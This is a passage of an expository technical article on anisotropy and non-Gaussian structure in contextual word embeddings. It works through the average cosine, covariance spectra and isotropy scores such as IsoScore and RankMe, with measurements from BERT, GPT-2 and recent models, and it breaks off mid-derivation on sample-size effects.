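# Anisotropy and non-Gaussian structure in contextual word embeddings

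## Contextual embeddings and what an isotropic Gaussian would look like

A contextual embedding is a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers that a language model assigns to a piece of text in a particular context. The numbers are coordinates, so each embedding is a vector, and a long text yields a cloud of vectors. Search tools, classifiers and studies of how models work internally rely on the geometry of that cloud, meaning which vectors lie close together, how long they are, and in which directions they spread.

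The isotropic Gaussian is the simplest cloud of points to reason about. It is centred at the origin, with the same width in every direction and independent coordinates that each follow a bell curve. Real embeddings instead share a common direction, vary far more in some directions than in others, include coordinates with extreme values, and depend on one another. Many statistical methods and many theories of language models still assume that embeddings are isotropic Gaussian. How much each difference matters depends on which property of the Gaussian a method or proof uses, so it helps to consider those properties separately.

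### From text to hidden states

BERT, a Google model used in many of the early measurements, is a convenient example. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that splits text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. The network also inserts tokens that don't represent words: a marker at the start of every input and a separator between sentences. For each token, it looks up a vector in an input table, then adds one vector for the token's position and another for the sentence the token belongs to.

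The sum passes through a stack of layers, 12 in the smaller version, BERT-base. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from the other tokens into each token's vector, and a small network then transforms each vector on its own. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. In BERT-base every hidden state has 768 coordinates, so a text of 100 tokens gives 100 points in 768 dimensions at each layer.

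These hidden states are the contextual embeddings. Older methods such as word2vec produce static embeddings, which give a word the same vector wherever it occurs. The Stanford AI Lab illustrates the difference with "mouse", which can mean a rodent or a device. A static method has a single vector for both meanings, while BERT computes a new one for each occurrence.

### What layer normalisation does to length

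Every layer of BERT ends with layer normalisation, which largely fixes the length of the vector. For a vector x with d coordinates, it computes their mean μ and standard deviation σ, then replaces each coordinate xᵢ with (xᵢ − μ)/σ. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) gives a short proof that this fixes the length. Subtracting μ leaves a vector of length √Σ(xᵢ − μ)², which equals √d·σ by the definition of σ, so dividing by σ gives a length of exactly √d. For BERT-base, that is √768, or about 27.7.

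*Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) describes layer normalization geometrically. Subtracting the average removes the vector's component along (1, 1, …, 1), and rescaling then gives the remainder length √d without changing its direction.

The network then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned bias, using the same gains and biases for every token. Riechers (2024), in *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm*, shows that the gain stretches the sphere of possible outputs into an ellipsoid and the bias moves it away from the origin. Actual lengths therefore differ somewhat from 27.7. This step can also make the coordinates' variances unequal or give all tokens a common mean.

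In many later models, each layer normalises a copy of the hidden state for its own use and adds its result to a running sum, which stays unnormalised. The Llama models also use RMSNorm, a variant of normalisation that doesn't subtract the mean. Gupta and colleagues passed one million tokens of Wikipedia through seven models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama-3-8B. The hidden states grew longer from layer to layer and their lengths varied widely, but normalisation cut the standard deviation of the lengths by a factor of 10 to 100. Measurements taken before and after normalisation in such models therefore describe different distributions.

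### Five claims in one assumption

The isotropic Gaussian is usually written N(0, I), where 0 is the mean and the identity matrix I is the covariance. A covariance matrix is a d × d table whose diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates and whose other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. In I, every variance is 1, which is only a choice of units, and every other entry is 0.

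To model an embedding as N(0, I) is to make four claims. In two dimensions, with coordinates x and y, it is easy to break each one and keep the other three:

1. The mean is zero. Shift a standard Gaussian cloud three units to the right, and only this claim fails.
2. The variance is equal in every direction. Give x a variance of 9 and leave y at 1. The cloud becomes an ellipse, still centred, with independent Gaussian coordinates.
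3. Each coordinate is Gaussian. Let x and y be two separate coin flips, each worth +1 or −1. The mean is zero and the covariance is the identity, but the "cloud" consists of the four corners of a square.
4. The coordinates are independent. Draw x from a Gaussian, then flip a coin to set y equal to x or to −x. Each coordinate alone is exactly Gaussian and their correlation is zero, yet all points lie on two crossing lines, and x determines the size of y.

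Papers on embeddings do not always separate the first two. *Zipfian Whitening* (Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues, 2024) defines them as separate symmetries, one of the mean and one of the covariance. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) instead measures isotropy by the average cosine between randomly chosen words, with 0 as the isotropic value. (The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.) This tests only the mean, so the ellipse in the second example would pass, since its average cosine is also 0.

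Theories of attention usually add a fifth claim, that the tokens in a text are independent draws. This can fail even when every token satisfies the other four, for example if one vector is drawn from N(0, I) and used for every token in the text.

Some current work still assumes independent, isotropic Gaussian inputs. *A Transformer-Derived Iterative Preconditioner* (2026) trains small attention-only networks on regression problems with 15 example tokens and one query, and draws each token's 15 input coordinates from N(0, I), independently of the other tokens. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) assumes independent tokens with identity covariance but doesn't specify the shape of the distribution, so the coin-flip square would serve as well as a Gaussian. Equal variance simplifies the training objective to a pure tensor-factorisation problem. Independence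 between tokens is especially hard to defend for hidden states, because attention computes each one from the others.

### Lengths and angles in 768 dimensions

The squared length of a vector drawn from N(0, I) in d dimensions is the sum of d squared coordinates that each average 1, so it averages d. Wegner (2021), in *Lecture Notes on High-Dimensional Data*, proves that the average length is within 1/√d of √d and that the variance of the length is at most 2 for every d. In the notes' simulations, the variance is near 0.5. When d is large, nearly all the vectors therefore lie in a thin shell far from the centre.

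The inner product of two independent vectors is a sum of d products, each with mean 0 and variance 1, so it has mean 0 and variance d. To turn it into a cosine, divide by the two lengths, whose product is close to d. The standard deviation of the cosine is then √d/d, or 1/√d. For d = 768 the predictions are:

| Quantity | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a vector | 27.7 | 0.7 |
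| Distance between two vectors | 39.2 | 1.0 |
| Inner product of two vectors | 0 | 27.7 |
| Cosine between two vectors | 0 | 0.036 |
| Angle between two vectors | 90° | 2.1° |

About three pairs in a thousand should have a cosine above 0.1, and fewer than one in ten million should have a cosine above 0.2. The average cosine over all pairs among 1,000 independent vectors varies much less, with a standard deviation of about 0.00005. Even an average as small as 0.01 would therefore lie nearly 200 standard deviations from the prediction.

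Agreement with the table is weaker evidence than disagreement. Layer normalisation gives every vector a length of √d before gain and bias are applied, so a BERT hidden state with a length near 27.7 is not evidence for a Gaussian. Cosines are limited in a similar way. In *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) derive the exact density of the angle θ between two random directions in p dimensions, which is proportional to (sin θ)^(p−2), and propose using the angles to test for spherical symmetry. This density depends only on direction, so every spherically symmetric cloud gives the same distribution of angles, however its lengths are distributed.

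### Which embeddings, and in which axes

Comparing embeddings with these numbers first requires deciding which embeddings to collect, such as one per vocabulary entry or one per occurrence in running text. Yokoi and colleagues give the frequency of "the" in English as about 5.9 in 100 and that of "isotropy" as about 3.5 in 100 million. An average over the vocabulary weights the two words equally, while an average over text gives "the" more than a million times the weight of "isotropy". Since frequent and rare words occupy different regions of the space, the two methods produce different means and covariances.

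The choice of weighting has practical effects. Yokoi and colleagues whitened the embeddings of BERT-base by subtracting the mean and rescaling them until their covariance was the identity, then tested them on a standard sentence similarity task. The unmodified embeddings scored 63.75. Whitening raised the score to 64.91 when every occurrence counted equally, but lowered it to 60.53 when they reweighted the occurrences so that every vocabulary entry counted equally.

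Each layer also has its own representation space, so a measurement from layer 3 does not carry over to layer 11. Ethayarajh includes the input layer as "layer 0", a baseline before any attention is applied.

A single special token can dominate a measurement. In many models, the token that marks the beginning of a text acquires massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few fixed coordinates. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) identifies these activations as the main reason hidden states in middle layers appear to collapse into a few directions. For example, if 99 vectors have length 28 and one has length 1,000, the long vector accounts for 93 per cent of the total squared length.

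The last choice is the set of axes. Rotating the axes preserves lengths, distances, cosines, a zero mean and equal variance in all directions, but it can change the properties of single coordinates. After a 45-degree rotation, each coordinate of the coin-flip square takes the values −√2, 0 and √2, and whenever one coordinate is nonzero the other is zero, so they are no longer independent. For the crossing lines of the fourth example, the same rotation raises the kurtosis of the coordinates from 3 to 6 (kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are, and 3 is the Gaussian value). N(0, I) is the exception because it is identical in every set of perpendicular axes.

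Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, used this fact on a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates. They treated the coordinates of each hidden state as a sample, computed its kurtosis, and averaged over many tokens. The result was far above 3 in the model's own axes and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. The high value shows that the model's own axes are special. The value near 3 is not evidence that the cloud is Gaussian, because a random rotation spreads the content of almost any vector over all coordinates in a Gaussian-looking way. Claims about the shape or independence of coordinates therefore depend on the choice of axes, which should be stated.

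### Isotropy before BERT

Researchers were already debating isotropy for static embeddings. Arora, Li and colleagues (2015) wrote *RAND-WALK* to explain why the inner product of two word vectors tracks the words' pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. In their model of text, a topic vector c wanders slowly over the unit sphere, and at each step the probability of a word with vector v is proportional to exp(⟨c, v⟩). Dividing by Z(c), the sum of these exponentials over the vocabulary, makes the probabilities sum to one. In general Z(c) changes with c, which makes the calculation intractable.

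Isotropy makes Z(c) nearly constant when the vocabulary is large. Arora and colleagues assume that each word vector v is drawn from a spherical Gaussian and multiplied by a random scalar s. For a given s, ⟨c, v⟩ is Gaussian with variance s²‖c‖², and the average of its exponential is exp(s²‖c‖²/2). Every c has length 1, so this average is the same for every c. With Z(c) nearly constant, the mutual information of two words is their inner product divided by d, plus an error. Assuming a random s is weaker than assuming N(0, I). Because s varies from word to word, the coordinates have heavier tails than a Gaussian and depend on one another through s.

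Arora and colleagues tested the assumption on vectors for 68,430 words from Wikipedia. For 1,000 random choices of c, Z(c) mostly stayed within 10 per cent of its average. The smallest singular value of the word-vector matrix, which reflects the spread in the narrowest direction, was 11, while the quadratic mean of all the singular values was 34.3. They interpreted both results as support for isotropy.

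Neither check is good at detecting a shared mean, however. Suppose all vectors shared a component half as long as the average vector, which would give random pairs a cosine of about 0.25. In 300 dimensions a random c is almost perpendicular to that component, so Z(c) would typically change by only about 12 per cent at the scale used in the test. The shared component would also add one large singular value, but the second check concerns the smallest.

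In *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling* (2017), Mimno and Thompson trained 50-dimensional skip-gram vectors on Wikipedia text. Skip-gram, a variant of word2vec, gives each word a word vector and a context vector. Training pulls a word's vector towards the context vectors of words that occur near it and pushes it away from the context vectors of randomly sampled words. Mimno and Thompson checked 400 words, from very common to rare, and found that all of their vectors had a large positive inner product with the mean word vector. The word vectors occupied a narrow cone, and the context vectors pointed the opposite way. Vectors from GloVe, a similar method without negative sampling, showed neither pattern.

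As Mimno and Thompson raised the number of random samples, S, from 1 to 15, the word vectors' average inner product with their mean rose. They attribute this to early training, when each random word pushes about as hard as the one real neighbour pulls, so with S random words the two sets of vectors separate. The cone did little visible damage. When they flipped signs so that each coordinate had a positive mean, then set all remaining negative values to zero, the correlation with human judgements of word similarity fell only from 0.283 to 0.276 on one test and from 0.556 to 0.542 on another. Two years later Ethayarajh also reported narrow cones in the contextual embeddings of BERT and GPT-2.

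## The narrow cone: embeddings share a common direction

Ethayarajh compared three models: BERT-base, GPT-2, and ELMo, an older model that uses recurrent networks instead of attention. The input sentences came from the SemEval text-similarity tasks of 2012 to 2016, where the same words appear in different contexts. For example, "dog" appears in one sentence about a panda dog running on a road and in another about a dog with bacon on its back. Ethayarajh excluded words that appeared in fewer than five different contexts.

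In each layer, Ethayarajh drew 1,000 word occurrences at random and averaged the cosines between their vectors. In GPT-2 the average was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in layer 12. In BERT and ELMo it also tended to rise with depth, though BERT's second-to-last layer had a much higher average than its last. Only ELMo's input layer, which builds each word's vector from its letters alone, had an average near 0. Vectors drawn from N(0, I) would have an average of almost exactly 0, so the vectors in the contextual layers cannot have a zero mean.

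A high average cosine between random words changes how every other cosine should be interpreted. Ethayarajh was mainly interested in self-similarity, the average cosine between one word's vectors in different contexts. A self-similarity of 0.95 would mean that context hardly matters if random words averaged 0, but if they averaged 0.99, two uses of the word would be less alike than two unrelated words. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the random-word average at each layer. The adjusted self-similarity fell with depth in all three models. Function words such as "the" and "of" had some of the lowest values despite having few meanings, which suggests that the variety of contexts a word appears in affects its vectors more than its number of senses does.

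Subtracting the random-word average also caps the adjusted value at 1 minus that average, because no cosine exceeds 1. In GPT-2's last layer the average is close to 1, so the adjusted value can't be much above 0. Ethayarajh describes this layer's vectors as almost maximally context-specific, but that result partly reflects their shared direction.

Ethayarajh also estimated how well a single static vector could replace all of a word's contextual vectors. The paper took the largest share of variance in those vectors that lies along one direction, then subtracted the same share for randomly chosen words. The result averaged under 5 per cent in every layer of every model. Without the subtraction, the share was still under 5 per cent in BERT and ELMo but around 30 per cent in most layers of GPT-2. Ethayarajh concluded that static embeddings would be a poor replacement for contextual ones. Yet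 static vectors made from these single directions did well on standard tests. Those from BERT's first layer beat both GloVe and FastText, another static method, on six of nine benchmarks.

### What the average cosine measures

To see what a value such as 0.6 implies, write each embedding as x = m + z. Here m is the mean of the whole cloud and z is the deviation from it, with mean zero and covariance Σ. For two independent embeddings x and x′, the inner product is

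⟨x, x′⟩ = |m|² + ⟨m, z′⟩ + ⟨z, m⟩ + ⟨z, z′⟩.

The last three terms average to zero, so the average inner product is |m|². The average squared length of an embedding is |m|² + tr Σ, where the trace tr Σ is the sum of the variances of all coordinates. If the vectors have similar lengths, dividing the first quantity by the second gives the average cosine c:

c ≈ |m|² / (|m|² + tr Σ).

Suppose each of 768 coordinates has variance 1, so that tr Σ = 768. If every coordinate has a mean of 1, an offset of one standard deviation, then |m|² = 768 and c = 0.5. If one coordinate instead has a mean of 27.7 and the rest have a mean of 0, c is again 0.5, because 27.7² is about 768.

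These two clouds look very different in the model's own axes. In the first, the offset is spread across the coordinates. In the second, 767 coordinates are centred and one is extreme. Deleting any one coordinate leaves the first cloud's average cosine at 0.5, but deleting the extreme coordinate takes the second's to 0. The average cosine can't distinguish the clouds because it doesn't depend on the choice of axes, and if the deviations are Gaussian, a rotation turns one cloud into the other. The second cloud is plausible, since Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that a few outlier dimensions dominate the cosine in several models.

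The formula depends on Σ only through its trace, so the average cosine can rise either because the mean moves away from the origin or because the embeddings cluster more tightly around a fixed mean.

The formula is less reliable when vector lengths vary a lot, because a few very long vectors can dominate m and tr Σ, while every vector counts equally in an average of cosines. Scaling every vector to length 1, averaging the results, and squaring the length of that average gives the exact expected cosine for independent pairs, whatever the original lengths.

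Some studies report the shared direction itself. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses the average cosine of 10,000 random pairs and a mean-norm ratio, which is the length of the mean vector divided by the average length of the vectors. If all vectors have equal length, this ratio is the square root of the average cosine, so either score determines the other. If the squared ratio differed from the average cosine, that would indicate that long and short vectors point in different directions on average.

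### How narrow the cone is

The word "cone" suggests a tight bundle, which is accurate only if the angle between a typical vector and the axis m is small. The inner product ⟨x, m⟩ averages |m|². Dividing this average by |m| and by the typical length √(|m|² + tr Σ) gives a cosine of √c, so the angle is arccos(√c). The following values assume 768 coordinates, each with variance 1.

| Average cosine | Mean of every coordinate, if diffuse | Mean of one coordinate, if concentrated | Angle from the axis | Angle between two vectors |
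|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 13.9 | 63° | 78° |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 27.7 | 45° | 60° |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 33.9 | 39° | 53° |
| 0.9 | 3.0 | 83.1 | 18° | 26° |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 275.7 | 6° | 8° |

The cone in GPT-2's middle layers is wide, with vectors about 39 degrees from the axis. The vectors form a tight bundle only when their average cosine similarity is close to 1, as in GPT-2's last layer. Rather than filling the cone, the vectors lie in a thin layer near its surface. In the example with an average of 0.5, nearly all of them are between 41 and 49 degrees from the axis.

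However, even a 45-degree cone covers only about 1 in 10¹¹⁷ of all directions in 768 dimensions, compared with about 15 per cent in three dimensions. To lie within 45 degrees of the cone's axis, a direction must have a cosine of at least 0.707 with it, which is nearly 20 times the standard deviation of 0.036 for random directions.

The share of the sphere that embeddings occupy is therefore a poor test of narrowness. A cone reaching 80 degrees from its axis contains fewer than one in a million random directions, even though it corresponds to an average cosine of just 0.03. Embeddings that occupy a small share of the sphere can also still vary in every direction. In the example, subtracting the mean leaves a standard Gaussian cloud, with variance 1 in all 768 directions.

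### Spread within and between tokens

*Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (Yamagiwa and Shimodaira, 2024) splits the denominator of the cosine formula, the mean squared length Q, into two parts, Q = M + V. M is the squared length of the mean, and V is the total variance, tr Σ. The average cosine is therefore approximately M/Q, but M and V together give more information than the cosine alone.

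Grouping the embeddings by token splits the variance V further, into two parts that add up to V. All occurrences of "once", for example, form one group with its own mean. The within-token variance is the average spread of occurrences around their own token's mean, and the between-token variance is the spread of the token means around the mean of all the embeddings. Both weight each token by its frequency.

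Yamagiwa and Shimodaira measured these quantities in two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa (a retrained variant of BERT) and GPT-2. They used a 1 per cent sample of BookCorpus, a collection of books, which gave 739,106 sentences and about 12 million token embeddings. To limit the influence of extreme cases, they restricted the layer-by-layer results to tokens that occurred between 10 and 100,000 times. M generally made up a larger share of Q in deeper layers and tended to exceed V. The within-token part of V also grew relative to the between-token part.

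The first trend agrees with the rising cosines reported in 2019, but it can have different causes. In GPT-2, the total variance increased at every layer except the last, and its share of Q fell only because M grew faster. GPT-2's vectors were therefore spreading out even as their directions became more similar.

Some words' embeddings vary more with context than others'. In the sixth layer of BERT-base, "once" and "winked" have nearly equal mean squared lengths, 494 and 486. This total is the sum of the squared length of the mean and the variance, which are 240 and 254 for "once" and 405 and 81 for "winked". Two occurrences of "once" should therefore have a cosine of about 0.49, and two of "winked" about 0.83. In general, frequent tokens had means closer to the origin and larger variance, which fits the low self-similarity of function words.

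The strong inverse relationship between M and V for single tokens comes partly from layer normalisation. BERT and RoBERTa normalise at the end of each layer, which keeps Q almost constant, so a token with a larger M must have a smaller V. In the middle layer of RoBERTa-large, a straight line with slope −1.008 explains 99.9 per cent of the variation in V between tokens. GPT-2 doesn't normalise its hidden states at the end of each layer, and the relationship is much weaker, with a slope of about −0.2 at its steepest and about half of the variation explained.

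The split also clarifies both of Ethayarajh's corrected measures. When lengths are similar, raw self-similarity averaged over tokens is roughly M plus the between-token variance, divided by Q. Subtracting the random-word average, M/Q, leaves the between-token variance divided by Q. This difference must shrink as M's share of Q grows, even if the balance within V stays the same. The within-token share of V is not limited by M in this way, and it also rises with depth, so the conclusion that deeper layers are more context-specific holds without the subtraction.

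The finding that a static vector explains under 5 per cent needs careful interpretation. The most natural static vector for a word is the mean of its contextual vectors, which accounts for between 49 and 83 per cent of the mean squared length for the 34 example tokens that Yamagiwa and Shimodaira list. Read literally, Ethayarajh's definition doesn't subtract the word's mean, so the share along the best direction could never be lower than M/Q. The published figures for BERT are about a tenth of that minimum, so they almost certainly describe the variance left after subtracting each word's mean. Context therefore doesn't move a word mainly along one direction, but a static vector can still capture half or more of the word's squared length. Some of that comes from the direction all words share, which carries no information about the particular word.

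### A sixtyfold difference in input tables

*Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) compares six recent models and reports that the anisotropy of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, is about 60 times that of the next-highest model. The comparison uses static embeddings, the rows of each model's input table with one per vocabulary entry, so the figure doesn't describe hidden states.

The score in the figure is |m|, the length of the mean vector, not divided by the length of the vectors themselves. It is 21.99 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.35 for Llama-3.2-1B, a ratio of about 63. The ranking leaves out the smallest model, SmolLM2-135M, whose mean has length 2.18. Comparing GPT-OSS-120B with that model instead would cut the ratio to about 10. Shravan also gives the average cosine for each table. The last column below is the typical row length, estimated by solving the cosine formula for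 it.

| Model | Length of the mean | Average cosine | Implied length of a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.99 | 0.05 | about 98 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 2.18 | 0.45 | about 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.35 | 0.13 | about 1.0 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.26 | 0.06 | about 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.25 | 0.01 | about 2.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.19 | 0.02 | about 1.3 |

GPT-OSS-120B ranks fourth of the six by average cosine. Its mean vector is long mainly because all its vectors are long, roughly 100 times the length of Llama's. Multiplying every row of a table by 100 would multiply |m| by 100 and leave every angle unchanged. Its average cosine of 0.05 means that its rows are about 77 degrees from their common axis, so they don't form a narrow cone. SmolLM2-135M comes much closer, with its rows at about 48 degrees.

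### Hidden states in current models

Measurements of hidden states give much higher values. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, examined 21 models from the BLOOM, OPT, XGLM, Qwen3 and SmolLM3 families, with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. They ran 1,012 sentences, each in ten languages, through every model and took 10,000 tokens per language. They then averaged the cosine over 5,000 random pairs in each layer.

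The average exceeded 0.85 around mid-depth in all five families, though XGLM-4.5B dipped to 0.57 in the middle of the network. Some layers of OPT and Qwen3 reached 0.99 or more. In four of the families, the average rose quickly after the input, stayed on a long plateau and dropped sharply in the last two layers. GPT-2, by contrast, had its highest values at its output when measured in 2019. The cone therefore does not always narrow with depth.

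These models also illustrate how little we can infer from the average cosine about how the embeddings are otherwise distributed. Holmström and colleagues list an average cosine of 0.99 for both OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B. In the layers they chose for comparing languages, two directions hold 98 per cent of the variance in Qwen3-8B, while OPT-6.7B needs 3,477 of its 4,096 directions to reach that share.

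Other studies first average the token vectors of a text into one vector. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares unrelated questions in ten models, leaving out the instructions that all prompts share. The average cosine similarity ranges from 0.79 for Aya-Expanse-8B to 0.98 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 0.87 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.91 for Qwen3.5-27B.

These numbers are not comparable with cosines between single tokens. Averaging n independent tokens keeps the mean m but divides the variance by n, so the cosine rises to |m|² / (|m|² + tr Σ/n). With 15 tokens, a token-level cosine of 0.2 becomes 0.79 and one of 0.5 becomes 0.94. Tokens in the same question are not independent, so the real increase is smaller, but some of the high values in the ten models must come from averaging.

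The choice of vector can matter even more in models without attention. Mamba models, for example, carry a running state from one token to the next. *Lost in State Space* (2026) compares ten sentences on unrelated subjects such as cats, quantum mechanics and pizza. Their final states had cosines of about 0.9999, while the averaged token outputs of the same model had a mean cosine of 0.453.

Architecture doesn't explain the differences in any simple way. BERT, which uses attention in both directions, had lower cosines than GPT-2 in 2019. But *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) found the opposite pattern in Sheared-Llama-1.3B, a small model that normally attends only to earlier tokens. The version with attention in both directions had higher similarity between words in every layer.

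The clearest exception to the high values comes from Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*. They compared the last-token hidden states of 10,000 prompts taken from Wikipedia text. The average cosine similarity was around 0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and around 0.8 in Pythia-6.9B, with little change across layers. They left out the final layer, where an extra normalisation drastically alters the vectors.

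All three models went through the same procedure, so the gap between 0.2 and 0.8 reflects a difference between the models. Comparisons with the 21 multilingual models are less reliable because the two studies have no models in common and differ in language and choice of tokens. The cosines also depend on which tokens are paired. Schulte and Rügamer point out that Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) found that cosines rose through the layers of Llama when they compared tokens from the same prompt, which influence one another through attention.

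At an average cosine of 0.2, the mean accounts for only a fifth of the squared length, and typical vectors are 63 degrees from the axis, which is hard to describe as a narrow cone. The mean is still far from zero, since vectors drawn from N(0, I) with 4,096 coordinates, as in these models, would have cosines centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.016.

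## Unequal variance across directions, and the scores that measure it

Subtracting the mean from every embedding centers the cloud at the origin but doesn't change its shape. The variance can still be anything from equal in every direction to concentrated along one. OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B, for example, have the same average cosine but very different spreads. Researchers measure departures from isotropy with at least half a dozen scores. Some are affected only by unequal variance, others also by the mean, and one depends heavily on vector length.

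### The covariance spectrum and its summaries

The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix Σ, also known as principal components, are d perpendicular directions along which the embeddings are uncorrelated. The eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance along the i-th direction. The eigenvalues, sorted from largest to smallest, form the spectrum, and their sum is the total variance, tr Σ. The covariance is isotropic if all the eigenvalues are equal, and all the points lie on one line if only λ₁ is above zero.

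The simplest summary is the top component's share of the variance, p₁ = λ₁ / Σλᵢ. It contains no information about how the remaining variance is distributed. The participation ratio uses the whole spectrum:

R = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, R is exactly k, so it works as a count of the directions in use. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a softer version of matrix rank, because one extra, tiny eigenvalue raises the rank by 1 but hardly changes R. Squaring the eigenvalues gives the large ones most of the weight. R cannot exceed 1/p₁², however many other directions the cloud occupies.

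IsoScore looks more complicated. Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, rotate the cloud onto its n principal components, rescale the list of variances to length √n, and measure its distance from the list (1, 1, …, 1). Dividing that distance by its largest possible value gives a defect δ between 0 and 1, and the score is

((n − δ²(n − √n))² − n) / (n(n − 1)).

δ² equals (n − √(nR)) / (n − √n), so the inner bracket is √(nR) and the formula reduces to (R − 1)/(n − 1). IsoScore is therefore the participation ratio rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Rudman and colleagues found values below 0.18 in every layer of GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT, with no significant decline in deeper layers. In 768 dimensions, 0.18 corresponds to a participation ratio of about 139. Because R is never below 1, the scores for GPT and GPT-2 can show at most that one direction holds nearly all the variance.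 They don't support Rudman and colleagues' conclusion that these two models don't use even a single dimension isotropically.

Effective rank is another way to count directions. It treats the shares pᵢ = λᵢ / Σλⱼ as probabilities and takes the exponential of their entropy, exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ). Like R, it equals k for k equal eigenvalues, but it gives small eigenvalues more weight. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known version, a score for choosing between training runs of image models without labelled data. This score uses the singular values of the embedding matrix instead of the eigenvalues, and its definition has no centring step. For a centred cloud, singular values are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues, which makes the spectrum look flatter.

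Later papers have used the name RankMe with a changed formula. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) defines it with the eigenvalues of the covariance. *LAYERSCOPE* (2026), a study of video and multimodal models, reports the original RankMe alongside an effective rank computed after centring each coordinate and rescaling it to variance 1.

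The partition-function score I(W) comes from the sum Z(c) in Arora and colleagues' model of text. For embeddings w₁, …, w_N and a unit vector u, let F(u) = Σ exp(⟨u, wᵢ⟩). Then

I(W) = min F(u) / max F(u),

where u runs over the eigenvectors of WᵀW and W is the matrix with the embeddings as its rows. A perfectly isotropic cloud scores 1.

Nearest-neighbour methods use distances between points instead of the covariance. TwoNN, the most common one, records the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its two closest neighbours. On a surface with m dimensions, the number of points within a small radius r grows like rᵐ, so the ratio r₂/r₁ exceeds t with probability t⁻ᵐ. Fitting that curve to the observed ratios gives m, the intrinsic dimension. This quantity is local, so points along a tightly coiled wire have an intrinsic dimension of 1 even if the coil fills a room and its participation ratio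 is close to 3.

### An offset cloud and a stretched cloud

Two artificial clouds in 768 dimensions make the differences concrete. The offset cloud is a standard Gaussian shifted so that every coordinate has a mean of 1. The stretched cloud is a centred Gaussian with the same total variance, 768, of which one direction holds half. The other 767 directions have a variance of about 0.5 each. With unlimited samples, the scores are:

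| Score | N(0, I) | Offset cloud | Stretched cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Top component's share | 0.0013 | 0.0013 | 0.5 |
| Participation ratio | 768 | 768 | 4.0 |
| IsoScore | 1 | 1 | 0.004 |
| Effective rank, eigenvalues | 768 | 768 | 55 |
| RankMe, original | 768 | 708 | 708 |
| I(W) | 1 | 9 × 10⁻¹³ | 5 × 10⁻⁸⁴ |
| Intrinsic dimension | 768 | 768 | 768 |

The average cosine detects only the offset, and the four scores below it detect only the stretch. The original RankMe responds to both but doesn't distinguish between them. It doesn't centre the data, so it counts the squared mean as variance, and the offset cloud also appears to have half its spread in one direction. RankMe then takes square roots, which reduces that direction's share from 50 per cent to 3.5 per cent and makes both clouds look almost isotropic.

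The stretched cloud varies in all 768 directions, so its intrinsic dimension is 768, but one direction accounts for half the variance. Its participation ratio is 4 and its eigenvalue-based effective rank is 55. Both scores describe the same spectrum, and neither is the true number of dimensions.

The variant in *LAYERSCOPE* also depends on the axes. If the long direction of the stretched cloud lies along one of the model's coordinates, standardising shrinks that coordinate and raises the effective rank from 55 to 768. If the long direction runs diagonally through all the coordinates, each already has a variance of 1, so standardising changes nothing and the effective rank stays at 55.

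| Score | Ignores an offset | Ignores rotation | Ignores rescaling | Effect of a small sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top component's share | yes | yes | yes | small if one direction dominates |
| Participation ratio, IsoScore | yes | yes | yes | too low, unless the true value is small |
| Effective rank, eigenvalues | yes | yes | yes | too low |
| Effective rank, standardised | yes | no | yes | too low |
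| RankMe, original | no | yes | yes | too low |
| I(W) | no | yes | no | depends on a few extreme vectors |
| Intrinsic dimension (TwoNN) | yes | yes | yes | far too low in high dimensions |

The entry for I(W) under rotation contradicts Rudman and colleagues, who rotated a two-dimensional Gaussian cloud by 120 degrees and found that the score rose from 0.445 to 0.673. The eigenvectors rotate with the cloud, so the formula gives exp(−0.8), or 0.45, at every angle. The higher value matches exp(−0.4), which the formula gives for two directions 30 degrees away from the eigenvectors. A program would produce this error if it read the eigenvectors from the rows of a matrix that stores them in columns.

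### How many embeddings a score needs

Chance makes the eigenvalues of a sample more unequal than the true ones. For a model whose coordinates are all available, Chun and colleagues' approximation for the participation ratio comes down to

1/R(measured) ≈ 1/N + 1/R(true),

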